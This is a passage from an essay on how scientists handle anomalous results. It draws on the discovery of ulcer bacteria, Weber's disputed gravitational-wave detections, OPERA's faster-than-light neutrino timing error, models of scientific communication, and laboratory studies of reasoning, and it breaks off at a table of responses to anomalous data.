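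The 48-hour limit was sensible for the samples the laboratory usually handled, just as the 180-unit threshold in NASA's ozone software was sensible for typical ozone readings. But a failed culture was evidence against living bacteria only if two days were long enough for them to grow. The team had varied the conditions it considered part of the experiment, but nobody had thought to change the waiting time, which was laboratory routine.

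### Thirteen patients out of thirteen

Marshall's slides give these counts for the 100 patients:

| What the endoscope showed | Patients | With bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Duodenal ulcer | 13 | 13 (100%) |
| Stomach ulcer | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Inflamed-looking stomach | 42 | 23 (55%) |
| Nothing abnormal | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| All patients | 100 | 58 (58%) |

Some patients appear in more than one row. Warren had linked the bacteria to gastritis, which he diagnosed under the microscope, and the connection with duodenal ulcers surprised both him and Marshall. If the bacteria and duodenal ulcers were unrelated, a result this strong would occur about once in 2,000 studies. Marshall had asked the patients about every symptom he could think of, so a few associations were bound to turn up by chance, but one this strong would be unlikely to do so even in fifty comparisons.

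Sceptics could also cite the table. Half the patients with nothing visibly wrong carried the bacteria, so infection alone could not be enough to cause an ulcer. The bacteria might also have settled in stomachs that were already diseased, and a survey of patients at a single point in time cannot show whether the infection or the disease came first.

### How the first reports were received

In January 1983 Marshall submitted a summary to the Australian Gastroenterology Society's meeting. The society rejected it, though it accepted 59 of the 67 submissions. *The Lancet* printed letters from both men that year. They sent the journal their full paper in 1984. The editors wanted to publish it but, Warren says, could not find reviewers who believed it. Martin Skirrow, a bacteriologist who had heard Marshall speak in Brussels, had the work repeated in his own laboratory and got similar results. He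 told *The Lancet*, which soon published the paper unchanged.

Thagard separates three claims that were received differently: that the bacteria live in the stomach, that they cause ulcers, and that antibiotics cure ulcers. Bacteriologists accepted the first quickly, because anyone with the right stain and enough patience could check it. Many gastroenterologists resisted the second. Martin Blaser, an infectious disease specialist, heard Marshall speak in 1983 and thought he was a madman, but later became a leading researcher on the bacterium. The epidemiologist David Forman called the idea "totally crazy" and pursued it expecting to refute it, but his own research persuaded him that the infection was a major factor in stomach cancer as well as ulcers.

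Marshall thought his inexperience had helped him. If dogma is wrong, he said, "it's better to know nothing about it". Jonathan Shanklin had a similar advantage over Farman because he had no theory about when ozone should fall. But newcomers to a field also propose many ideas that specialists are right to ignore, and historians rarely record those.

### Marshall drinks the bacteria

Microbiologists traditionally prove that a microbe causes a disease by meeting Koch's postulates. They must find the microbe consistently in diseased tissue, grow it in pure culture and cause the disease by giving the culture to a healthy animal. Marshall had met the first two conditions but had failed to infect pigs, so in 1984 he tried to infect himself.

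A doctor first examined Marshall's stomach and found it healthy. Marshall then drank about a billion bacteria that he had grown from a patient with gastritis. He felt vaguely ill from the third day, had bad breath, and vomited between the fifth and eighth days. A biopsy on the eighth day showed gastritis, with the bacteria present.

The experiment was good evidence that the bacterium can inflame a healthy stomach, not just colonise one that is already inflamed. Marshall was the only subject, but a doctor had examined him beforehand, and severe gastritis was unlikely to appear by coincidence within eight days. The experiment did not show that the bacterium causes ulcers. Marshall told New Hampshire Public Radio (2005) that he had expected gastritis and "probably" an ulcer, but he developed only gastritis, which Thagard reports cleared up on its own.

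Popular accounts often say, incorrectly, that Marshall had an ulcer. Kao (2000), in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD*, writes that Marshall documented his own stomach ulcers and their cure with antibiotics. The title of a magazine article by Weintraub (2010), *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, contains the same error.

### What happened when the bacteria were removed

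In 1985 and 1986 Marshall, Warren and their colleagues ran a trial with 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. Each patient received either cimetidine, a standard drug that reduces acid, or bismuth, a metal compound that doctors had long given for stomach complaints and that Marshall had found to inhibit the bacteria. Each also received either an antibiotic or a placebo. The researchers assigned the treatments at random, and neither patients nor doctors knew who had received what. Thagard gives the results according to whether the bacteria survived:

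| | Bacteria gone | Bacteria still present |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcer healed | 92% | 61% |
| Ulcer returned within 12 months | 21% | 84% |
| Active ulcer after seven years | 3% | 20% |

The most important observation was that ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking drugs that reduce acid. These drugs healed most ulcers, but the acid theory did not explain the relapses.

The table compares patients by what happened to their infection, which the researchers could not assign at random. Patients who cleared the bacteria might also have differed in some other way that helped their ulcers. Comparing patients by treatment avoids this problem, and Marshall's slides give a cure rate of 80 per cent for bismuth with an antibiotic and 10 per cent for the acid-reducing drug. Groups in Amsterdam, Houston and Vienna published supporting trials in 1990, 1991 and 1993.

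The US panel met in February 1994 and concluded that the infection plays an important part in causing ulcers. Some doctors still disagreed. In 1995 John Graham objected that nobody had produced an ulcer by giving someone the bacteria, so Koch's third condition remained unmet. Thagard replies that removing a suspected cause and watching the disease disappear is also an experiment, which Koch could not perform because he had no antibiotics.

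### Were the doubters unreasonable?

In the heroic version of this story, two outsiders defeated a closed-minded profession. The Nobel Prize press release praised the tenacity with which they "challenged prevailing dogmas", and Weintraub writes that the medical elite did not want to hear that it was wrong. Marshall says in his slides that others rejected the work for eight years because it fell outside the paradigm of the time.

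Science-Based Medicine, a site that criticises unproven treatments, replies that doctors had good evidence for the acid theory. Reducing acid healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent for a placebo. Antibiotics have side effects, and each works against only some bacteria, so a doctor could not responsibly prescribe one before knowing what it was supposed to kill.

The dates mostly support this reply. In 1983 Marshall and Warren had found an association in 13 patients but had no controlled trial of a cure. They published one in 1988, and the panel met in 1994, four years after the Amsterdam trial. That is fairly quick for a change in the standard treatment of a common disease. The doubters were right to withhold acceptance in 1983, but this does not excuse refusing the work a hearing, since a society that accepted 88 per cent of submissions could have given Marshall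 a few minutes without endorsing him.

John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, had a harder time. From 1958 he treated ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics, eventually in about 30,000 patients by his own estimate. In 1967 he asked the health minister for a trial comparing his pills in 50 patients with the usual treatment in 50 others. He wrote that he could understand officials refusing to approve his remedy, but not refusing to test it. They refused, and a medical disciplinary committee fined him the following year. He never identified a bacterium, and his surviving notes do not record each patient's outcome, so nobody knows how well the pills worked. At the time he would have been hard to tell from a quack, but the trial he proposed would have been an inexpensive way to check whether his treatment worked.

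### Resistance as an obstacle and as a filter

The sociologist Bernard Barber listed the reasons scientists resist new findings in *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery* (1961). Some are intellectual, such as commitment to an existing theory, fixed views about proper method, and religious belief. Others are social, in that scientists may discount work by people of low standing or from another specialty, and societies, rival schools and older researchers may defend established views. Barber also cited Max Planck's complaint that new truths win mainly because their opponents die. Economists have since tested this claim using the deaths of leading scientists.

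One of Barber's examples is a paper that Lord Rayleigh submitted to the British Association. His name was missing from it, and the committee rejected it as the work of a crank. When the committee learned who had written the paper, they found merit in it after all.

Several of Barber's sources of resistance fit the ulcer case. Gastroenterologists had a theory to defend, Marshall was an unknown trainee, and bacteriologists, who had no stake in the acid theory, accepted the bacterial explanation sooner. But one could use a list this long to explain almost any rejection, including a correct one. To show that bias delayed an idea, one would have to compare it with equally well-supported ideas that did not face the same obstacle.

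Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, defended scientists' resistance to new ideas even though he had suffered from it. During the First World War he proposed a theory of adsorption, or how gases cling to solid surfaces. Leading scientists dismissed it because it seemed to conflict with what they knew about the forces between atoms, and it was vindicated only decades later, after scientists came to understand those forces differently. In *The Potential Theory of Adsorption* (1963), he argued that science could not work without such resistance. Journals receive far more mistaken claims than revolutionary ones, he reasoned, and scientists cannot investigate them all. They therefore have to presume that evidence against a well-established view is faulty, and ignore much of it without being able to say what is wrong. Polanyi accepted that scientists would sometimes reject a true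 idea this way, as they had rejected his.

His argument needs some way for a true idea to still gain acceptance. Skirrow provided one for Marshall and Warren when he repeated their work. His result gave *The Lancet* a reason to publish that did not depend on whether reviewers found the idea plausible. Lykoudis had nothing similar, because he had no bacterium for others to look for and nobody was willing to run his trial.

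### Why a community gains from unlikely ideas

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a choice that is sensible for each scientist may be bad for the group. If everyone weighs the same evidence in the same way and works on the most promising approach, nobody tries the others. A community does better by spreading its effort, because a researcher may add a lot to an approach nobody else is trying but adds little to one that nineteen others already work on.

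Suppose ten researchers want to find the cause of a disease, and only one of two approaches can succeed. If all ten take the more promising approach, their chance of success is 60 per cent. If two of them switch to the other approach, the remaining eight still have a 58 per cent chance, and the two have a 15 per cent chance. Splitting the group therefore raises the total chance of success to 73 per cent, even though the two who switch will probably fail.

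Kitcher thought that ambition could produce such a split without anyone planning it. If all ten researchers work on the favourite and are equally likely to win the credit, each has a 6 per cent chance of winning it. A researcher with a 10 per cent chance of succeeding alone on the neglected approach would do better to switch, even without believing that the approach was likely to be right. This works only if scientists can estimate such chances and find funding for the unlikely option. By the 1940s almost nobody was looking for ulcer bacteria, so the incentives were evidently too weak.

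### Zollman's model

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, asked how communication affects such choices, and used ulcers as his main historical example. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the simplest version of his model. A group of researchers can use treatment A, which they know succeeds half the time, or treatment B, which they know is either slightly better or slightly worse. B is in fact better. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that B is better and uses whichever treatment seems better to them, but using A produces no evidence about B. They then update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they communicate with.

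Zollman compared a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results, with a cycle, in which each researcher sees only the results of two neighbours. The complete network reached agreement faster, but the cycle was more likely to settle on B. In a complete network, a run of unlucky results can persuade everyone to abandon B, and then no one gathers more evidence about it. In a cycle, some researchers do not see those results immediately, so they keep testing B and can later persuade the others to return to it.

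A small calculation shows the danger. Suppose B succeeds 60 per cent of the time and doctors try it on ten patients. The probability of four or fewer successes is

Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.6<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.4<sup>10−*k*</sup> for *k* = 0 to 4, which is about 0.17.

So B, the better treatment, looks worse than A about one time in six. If one fully connected group relies on that result, everyone may drop B. If three groups treat ten patients each and judge separately, all three drop it with probability 0.17<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.005. The separate groups have three times as many patients in total, but if they pooled all 30 results and dropped B when fewer than half the patients recovered, they would still drop it with probability 0.10.

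Keeping the groups separate also makes a bad treatment more likely to survive. If B really succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, at least one of the three groups would see six or more successes with probability 0.42, compared with 0.17 for a single group. But a group misled in this way would keep using B and would probably discover its mistake, whereas a community that drops a good treatment gets no further results that could correct the error.

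### When less communication helps

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with a wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each, and found that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard. Zollman had set A's success rate at 50 per cent and B's at 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when B's rate was 51 per cent, and vanished at 52.5 per cent. The advantage was larger when researchers ran fewer trials per round, and smaller in bigger communities. With 100 researchers and B at 50.1 per cent, the cycle chose correctly in every run and the complete network in 99.12 per cent of runs, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20.

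They also argue that there are better remedies than sharing less data, which seems perverse when data are scarce. A community can instead demand more evidence before it drops an idea. In the example above, a pooled trial of about 150 patients would reduce the risk of wrongly dropping B to roughly 0.005. A community can also rely on researchers who are stubborn, or who sometimes test the option they think is worse. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers who explored in this second way did better in the complete network than in the cycle. In all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, a community benefits when its members disagree for a while before they settle on an answer, as Zollman had concluded.

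Most researchers had stopped considering bacteria before Palmer's study could mislead them, so the history of ulcers is a poor example of too much communication. Radomski and colleagues add that when a flawed result spreads widely, more people can notice the flaw, and they doubt that historians will easily find a better example. Kitcher's argument fits the case more closely. For decades, few people were willing to work on the bacterial hypothesis, and Warren returned to it only because he saw something odd in a routine biopsy.

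## Weber's gravitational waves and OPERA's neutrinos: anomalies that were errors

In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime that general relativity predicts. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA particle experiment reported that neutrinos, which have almost no mass, seemed to travel faster than light. Both results were wrong. The OPERA team found the likely cause within five months, and repeat measurements confirmed the error within nine. Physicists had rejected Weber's claim by about 1975, but he defended it until he died in 2000.

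Marshall and Warren also persisted when most specialists disagreed with them, and they were right. It is hard to tell persistence like theirs from Weber's before anyone knows the outcome.

### Weber's bars

A passing gravitational wave should very slightly stretch and squeeze any object. APS's *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves* describes how Weber, at the University of Maryland, tried to detect this effect with solid aluminium cylinders about 2 metres long and 1 metre across, hung from steel wires. A wave would set a bar vibrating at about 1,660 hertz, and crystals around its middle would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. The random motion of its atoms also changed the bar's length by less than the diameter of a proton, and Weber expected a signal not much bigger than this noise.

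With one bar, Weber could not tell a wave from a random fluctuation, so he used two. Fluctuations in separate bars are independent, but a wave would disturb both almost simultaneously. He looked for times when both signals rose above a threshold within the same half-second. Some of these coincidences happen by chance. To estimate how many, physicists shift one record in time against the other and count again, since no wave can cause a match between different moments. If there are more coincidences without the shift, that is evidence of a common cause.

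In 1969 Weber reported about two dozen coincidences in 81 days between a detector bar in Maryland and another 1,000 kilometres away, near Chicago. (*A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) gives the number in the announcement as 17.) He calculated that chance would produce some of them only once in hundreds or thousands of years. The next year he claimed 311 coincidences in seven months, concentrated in the direction of the centre of the Milky Way.

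Weber reported detecting gravitational waves at about 1,000 times the rate calculated from general relativity, according to *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, a Nautilus essay by Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes on the history and philosophy of experiments.

### The other groups find nothing

About ten groups tried and failed to repeat Weber's result, according to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010). Richard Garwin of IBM built a similar detector that recorded one pulse in six months. *Gravitation radiation observations* (2017) describes that pulse as most likely noise.

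A detector may find nothing because it does not work, so Weber's critics tested theirs by sending acoustic pulses of known energy into the bars, and they detected the pulses. Neither Weber nor the critics could detect such pulses with his method of analysis. He argued that real waves might produce longer pulses, which his method would catch and theirs would miss. The critics then analysed their own data with his method and still found no waves. They also exchanged data and programs to check one another's work.

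They found two especially damaging mistakes. Weber admitted that an error in a computer program had created false coincidences between his detectors. He had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose recordings were actually made four hours apart. He had accidentally run the shifted-record test on his own procedure, and the procedure had found an excess that no wave could have caused.

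APS notes that Weber did not set his threshold consistently or precisely, which may explain how he found a false signal. Suppose an analyst tries 20 independent settings on pure noise. The chance that at least one gives an excess of two standard deviations or more is 1 − 0.977<sup>20</sup>, or about 37 per cent. Settings tried on the same data are not independent, so the real risk would be smaller, but the analyst would not know how much smaller.

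Weber answered many of these criticisms. In 1976 he and his colleagues reported an excess of more than three standard deviations that persisted when they varied the threshold. In 1977 he wrote that he had taken no direct part in processing the data since 1972, and that his group could now detect artificial signals it occasionally added. According to Franklin, nobody thought the 1976 defence worth answering. Ignoring it saved time, but left a reasonable reply to a fair criticism unexamined.

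His other defences held up less well. In 1970 he suggested that a weak wave might release energy stored in the metal, which would make the bars more sensitive than anyone thought. Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this by feeding pulses too weak to detect into their bar for two months, and none became detectable. A joint run with a group in Rome in 1978 gave an excess of about 3.6 standard deviations, but only in the first of three periods. *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) adds that laser detectors far more sensitive than any bar have seen no events of the size Weber claimed. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016) mentions one unresolved result, a correlation between events in bars and the neutrinos from a supernova in 1987.

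### Collins and Franklin on calibration

The sociologist Harry Collins used this case in his book *Changing Order* (1985) to argue for what he called the experimenters' regress. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but if physicists disagree about whether detectable waves exist, they don't know what the right result is and can't use it to judge detectors. Collins contrasted this with the case of a scientist who struggled to build a copy of a new kind of laser but could always tell whether it worked, because everyone agreed that a working one should vaporise concrete.

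Collins argued that calibration need not break the circle, although it seems to. Calibration uses an artificial pulse as a substitute for a gravitational wave, and Weber could have refused to accept that the two affect a bar in the same way. In Collins's view, scientists end such disputes by negotiation, in which careers and other interests play a part.

Franklin replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics*, which he co-wrote, that physicists reached a reasoned judgement based on the evidence. The critics had calibrated their detectors, tried both methods of analysis and confirmed one another's results, while Weber's work contained known errors. Franklin concedes in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case is atypical, because in most experiments nobody disputes the calibration signal. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument,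 empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, argues that calibration and measurement can be closely entangled without producing a regress.

The two are closer than they sound, since Collins denies saying that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. He is right that calibration did not settle the matter by logic alone, for the reason Duhem gave: Weber could always blame an auxiliary assumption. But the regress does not apply to the program error and the four-hour gap, because people could recognize both as mistakes without knowing what a gravitational wave looks like or whether one had ever reached the Earth.

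### Sixty nanoseconds early

OPERA was a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. It recorded neutrinos that CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent through 730 kilometres of rock. Its main purpose was to observe neutrinos changing from one type to another, but it could also time them. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova et al., 2011) reported that 16,111 neutrinos had arrived on average 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. That lead would put them about 18 metres ahead of light after a journey that takes light about 2.4 milliseconds.

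The team could not time each neutrino's flight. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a target in bursts lasting 10.5 microseconds, and any proton in a burst might have produced the neutrino that OPERA caught. The team therefore added up the measured shapes of the bursts and found the time shift that best matched them to the neutrinos' arrivals. The team had measured the distance between the two sites to within 20 centimetres and synchronised their timing with atomic clocks and satellite receivers.

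Random scatter contributed an uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds, and known sources of systematic error contributed 7.4. Together they give

√(6.9<sup>2</sup> + 7.4<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 10.1 nanoseconds,

and 60.7 is six times that. Chance would very rarely produce a deviation of six standard deviations, but the calculation includes only the errors that the team had listed. One item on the list was an 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carried the time signal from the surface to OPERA's master clock. The team gave its delay as 40,996 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of 1. They had measured it by two methods, in 2006 and 2007, and the results agreed.

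The team had also blinded its analysis by using outdated settings until it had finished every calibration. These settings gave a meaningless early arrival of 1,048.5 nanoseconds, so nobody could steer the analysis towards a preferred answer. The team then compared day with night and summer with other seasons and found no significant differences, but neither the blinding nor these comparisons would reveal a constant error in the clock.

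### The case against, and the request for help

There were strong reasons to doubt the result. Physicists had searched for violations of relativity many times and found none. A supernova seen in 1987 allowed a more direct comparison. If its neutrinos had exceeded the speed of light by the same fraction as OPERA's, about 2.5 parts in 100,000, they would have arrived about four years before the light after travelling some 160,000 light years. Instead they arrived within hours of it, and Adam and colleagues cited the resulting limit of 2 parts in a billion on any difference from the speed of light.

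The supernova did not quite rule out OPERA's result, because its neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, and speed might have depended on energy. The OPERA team compared neutrinos with average energies of 13.9 and 42.9 gigaelectronvolts and found no such dependence, but this range was much too narrow to extend down to the energies of the supernova neutrinos.

Some OPERA members wanted an independent check of the timing analysis before publication. Physics World reports that the discussion became so heated that the collaboration put the decision to a vote. On 23 September 2011 the team presented the result at CERN and asked other physicists to scrutinise it. In their paper, they wrote that they "deliberately do not attempt any theoretical or phenomenological interpretation". CERN (2011) called for independent measurements and considered a change to relativity unlikely.

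### A loose fibre and a faulty clock

In October and November CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, so the team could match each neutrino to its own pulse. The 20 neutrinos they recorded still arrived early. The result ruled out a mistake in matching the bursts, but the test relied on the same clock and the same fibre.

The team measured the fibre's delay again in December 2011 and February 2012. On 23 February CERN announced two possible faults, which acted in opposite directions:

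| Fault | Effect on the measured flight time | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Badly connected fibre, which delivered the time signal late | Too short | About 73 ns |
| Oscillator that kept the master clock's time between signals | Too long | About 13 ns |
| **Both together** | **Too short** | **About 60 ns** |

Because the signal arrived late, OPERA's clock ran behind and recorded the neutrinos as early. The physicist Matt Strassler explained on his blog, Of Particular Significance (2012), that the clock fault reduced the resulting shift to about 60 nanoseconds. The 13 nanoseconds in the table is the size of that reduction.

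A neighbouring detector, LVD, showed when the fault began. High-energy particles called muons sometimes cross both detectors horizontally, coming from a direction in which the mountain is unusually thin. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, used 306 of these muons to compare the detectors' clocks. OPERA's was off by 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9, from August 2008 to December 2011. The fibre delay measured in 2006 and 2007 was therefore probably correct at the time, but it changed before OPERA timed the first neutrino included in its 2011 paper.

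ICARUS, another experiment under the same mountain, had its own timing system and had recorded seven neutrinos from the short pulses. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, March 2012) reported a speed consistent with that of light. CERN sent more pulses in May, and on 8 June it announced that OPERA, ICARUS, LVD and a fourth experiment, Borexino, had all measured speeds consistent with that of light. OPERA's corrected original data showed the neutrinos arriving 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, a difference well within the uncertainty.

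### Why OPERA's case closed faster

OPERA's result was easier to check than Weber's because the neutrino source could be switched on when needed. CERN could send a new beam on request, and four detectors could observe it. Weber's critics had to wait for whatever reached their bar detectors from space, and if they detected nothing in 1973, that did not prove there had been no waves in 1969.

OPERA had also published every delay in its timing chain with an uncertainty, so anyone could see which parts of the chain to test with new measurements. Weber's coincidences depended on partly subjective choices, and his critics never traced all the coincidences to one cause. They didn't need to, because when several calibrated detectors fail to reproduce a result, scientists can be justified in rejecting it before anyone knows what went wrong.

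OPERA's request for outside help was useful, but the team found the loose fibre itself while rechecking its equipment. Similarly, the chemists who answered Rayleigh's letter to *Nature* did not identify argon. Outsiders gave OPERA suggestions and, more importantly, clocks that did not share its fault. A request for scrutiny is therefore likely to achieve more if someone else can repeat the measurement.

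The authors had drawn no conclusion about relativity, so they had little to retract. Even so, the experiment's two leaders, spokesperson Antonio Ereditato and physics coordinator Dario Autiero, resigned at the end of March 2012 after votes of no confidence. Scientific American's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* reports months of internal tension and leaks, so it is hard to say how much the decision to publish counted against them. According to VOA, Ereditato still defended the decision as a normal step in science.

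### Were there signs at the time?

Evidence of OPERA's timing error was available before the announcement. By the end of 2010, LVD and OPERA had detected about 200 of the same muons. The time difference between the two detections scattered by about 74 nanoseconds from one muon to the next, so an average over 50 muons would have been precise to about 10 nanoseconds. That was enough to reveal a jump of 73 nanoseconds, but the two groups were studying cosmic-ray showers and compared their clocks only after OPERA had reason to suspect its own.

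In 1969 the main reason to doubt Weber's result was its excessive event rate. But physicists could not be sure what sources the sky contained, so building a few more bar detectors was a sensible response. By 1975 the evidence against it was much clearer. A real signal should become easier to see as detectors improve, but Weber's events did not appear in the newer ones. His procedure had also missed pulses that were present and found coincidences where none were possible.

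Failed replications alone are a poor reason to stop, because a failure counts against an effect only if the attempt could have detected it, as the discarded culture plates in Perth showed. Weber's critics had shown that their detectors could, by adding artificial pulses to their bars. Before continuing, a researcher who wants to persist can ask whether their own method detects a planted signal, whether it finds nothing in data that cannot contain one, and what result would count as a failure.

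### Rules for stopping

Weber's career also shows that a community can stop believing a researcher and still test his new ideas. One sensitive experiment can take much less effort than years of argument. In 1984 Weber claimed that a hand-held sapphire crystal could scatter neutrinos vastly more strongly than theory allowed. Several theorists found mistakes in his calculation. Franson and Jacobs tested the claim anyway in 1992, arguing that potentially important experiments are worth repeating whether or not theory can explain them. Weber's earlier results implied a force of 0.86 on their scale, but they measured 0.0033, with an uncertainty of 0.0030.

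Deciding when to stop looking for errors is just as important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (2002) describes the historian Peter Galison's finding that physicists end an experiment when they believe the result would stand up in court. Their expectations can influence that decision. Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron and stopped looking for errors when they got the value 1, which their model predicted. Later measurements disagreed with that value.

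OPERA's team kept searching for errors because its result was hard to believe. If the clock fault had been as large as the fibre fault, the two would have cancelled, the neutrinos would have appeared to travel at the speed of light, and the team would have had little reason to measure the fibre again. To guard against this, researchers can list their checks before seeing the result and complete all of them even if the result is what they expected.

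## What studies of many scientists add to the case histories

Einstein and de Haas stopped looking for errors once they had the value they expected. We can't tell from famous cases how often scientists do this, because historians usually chose those cases for their outcomes. A psychologist who records every meeting of a laboratory, or a sociologist who counts every paper in a database, also captures the surprises that led nowhere.

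*How scientists think* describes a year Dunbar spent in four molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He taped their weekly meetings, where one member presents new results and the others ask questions about them, and he interviewed presenters before and after. He chose the laboratories because they were eminent, so his subjects were more successful than most scientists. But he followed projects from the start, before anyone knew how they would end, and some failed.

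### Most results were unexpected

In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, including Dunbar, counted every result that scientists presented at 12 meetings in three laboratories.

| Results | Number |
|---|---|
| Presented at the meetings | 417 |
| Inconsistent with the scientists' prediction | 223 |
| – first explained by a fault in the method | 196 |
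| – first explained by theory | 27 |
| Inconsistent results that the scientists followed up | 154 |
| Inconsistent results that appeared again | 84 |
| – now explained by theory | 51 |
| – still explained by a fault in the method | 33 |

More than half the results contradicted a prediction, and the scientists first blamed the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, for 88 per cent of those. They explained in interviews that methods often fail, and the later rows of the table support this. Of the 154 surprises they followed up, 70 did not recur and 33 recurred but still looked like faults, so about two-thirds gave no reason to change a theory. The other 51 did give a reason, which the scientists would have missed if they had stopped at their first explanation. They never followed up the remaining 69 surprises, so nobody knows what those would have shown. The table records only the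 explanations the scientists proposed, which may have been wrong.

When a result matched the prediction, the scientists typically moved on to the next experiment, so an artefact that happened to produce the predicted value would have had a good chance of going undetected.

Fugelsang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 32 volunteers. Each volunteer judged six sets of 40 patients. Before each set they read a plausible reason why a red pill should improve mood, a reason to expect no effect, or something neutral, and then they saw the patients one at a time. Each kind of text came up twice, once with strong evidence and once with weak. The strength of the evidence was

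Δ*P* = *P*(happy, given the red pill) − *P*(happy, given a blue pill),

which was either 0.7 or 0.3. After 10, 20 and 30 patients, strong evidence raised the volunteers' ratings of the pill more in the sets that began with a plausible reason for it to work. After 40 patients this difference was no longer statistically significant. It may only have become too small to detect with 32 people, but the direction matches what happened in the laboratories, where repetition made scientists take a surprise more seriously.

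### What group meetings changed

*How Scientists Reason* (Baker, 1994), a thesis Dunbar supervised, analysed four meetings of the fourth laboratory, which studied immunology. Presenters reasoned about unexpected results in 164 passages and about expected ones in 43. They offered 87 of the 164 without prompting, so they were not simply responding to pressure from colleagues. Their colleagues were also interested in the unexpected results. Dunbar, apparently describing the same four meetings, counts 176 exchanges about unexpected results and 23 about expected ones.

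Both accounts cover 70 experimental conditions and class 22 of the results as expected. But Baker classes 27 as unexpected, while Dunbar classes 18 as unexpected and more as cases where the scientists had no clear prediction. If trained coders with transcripts and interviews can differ on nine cases out of 70, any estimate of how often results surprise scientists is approximate. Baker also chose one of her two presenters because he had made an important discovery at one of the meetings, so her sample has some of the same selection bias as the case histories.

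Dunbar found that scientists did ignore surprises in one situation, when the result came early in a project and contradicted only an auxiliary assumption that they had made to get the experiment working. They paid attention to early results that contradicted a central assumption of the field, and to any surprise late in a project. Ignoring such early surprises about auxiliary assumptions saves time, because an early surprise often means that the experiment is not working yet. Rayleigh's nitrogen result fits this pattern, because the purity of his gas was an auxiliary assumption but the discrepancy appeared when he thought the work was finished.

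Colleagues also corrected one another's conclusions. At one meeting, a researcher studying HIV drew 11 general conclusions from his data, and the others narrowed, widened, replaced or discarded seven of them. At another, a researcher reported finding two kinds of immune cell in both the heart and the joints, although he had expected each kind in only one organ. The head of the laboratory asked what the two kinds had in common. Before the meeting ended, the group concluded that entering an organ and starting a disease there were separate processes. Until then, everyone had treated them as one.

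One week, one month, three months and nine months after the discovery, Dunbar asked the researcher how it had happened. The researcher never mentioned the analogies the group had used or that others had done part of the reasoning. Much of what historians know about Bell, Shanklin and Marshall comes from interviews the three scientists gave decades afterwards, so those accounts may well leave out similar contributions.

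### Scientists alone with their data

Meetings show how scientists treat results that someone has already decided to present. In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton filmed scientists at an earlier stage, looking through new data in their own offices. Two astronomers studied images of a ring-shaped galaxy for 53 minutes, and a physicist spent 15 minutes checking a computer model of a laser striking a pellet. The astronomers talked to each other, and the physicist thought aloud, having practised beforehand.

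The astronomers remarked on 27 features of the data, nine of which were anomalous. For the physicist it was four out of nine. Someone noticed an anomaly every four to six minutes, and they kept returning to it:

| Average number of later mentions | Anomalies | Expected features |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomers, same image | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Astronomers, later images | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Physicist, same image | 5.0 | 1.2 |
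| Physicist, later images | 7.7 | 5.2 |

In one region of the galaxy, the astronomers saw plenty of gas but no new stars. They tried several explanations and agreed to move on. "Can't ignore it," one said, and then, "Gloss over it." Over the next 20 minutes they came back to it repeatedly, proposed four more explanations and discussed whether collecting more data would be worthwhile. The physicist announced that he was finished, then interrupted himself to reconsider an odd growth pattern that he had seemingly explained two images earlier.

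The scientists proposed an explanation for most anomalies almost at once, but rarely did so for expected features. The astronomers then tested their explanations mainly against the image, by checking whether neighbouring parts of the galaxy showed the same thing. Bell did something similar with her old charts. The astronomers also complained about noise in their data, so they pursued anomalies without trusting every reading.

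Trickett, Trafton and Schunn (2009), in *How Do Scientists Respond to Anomalies?*, suggest that how scientists investigate an anomaly depends on their field and experience. Physicists mentally simulated a process to see whether it would produce the anomaly. Expert weather forecasters mentally altered an image, while novice forecasters compared one image with another.

Three people are too few to estimate a general rate. More fundamentally, the researchers could count only anomalies that the scientists mentioned. An anomaly that nobody saw left no trace in the recording, so these studies measure persistence after noticing but not the share of anomalies that scientists notice. Measuring that share requires planting an anomaly, as experimenters did when they hid a gorilla in a data set.

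### Seven ways to respond

Not everyone who notices an anomaly pursues it. In *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, Chinn and Brewer (1992) sorted the possible responses into seven types, based on whether a person accepts the data, whether they explain the data, and whether they change their theory.

| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains them? | Changes the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
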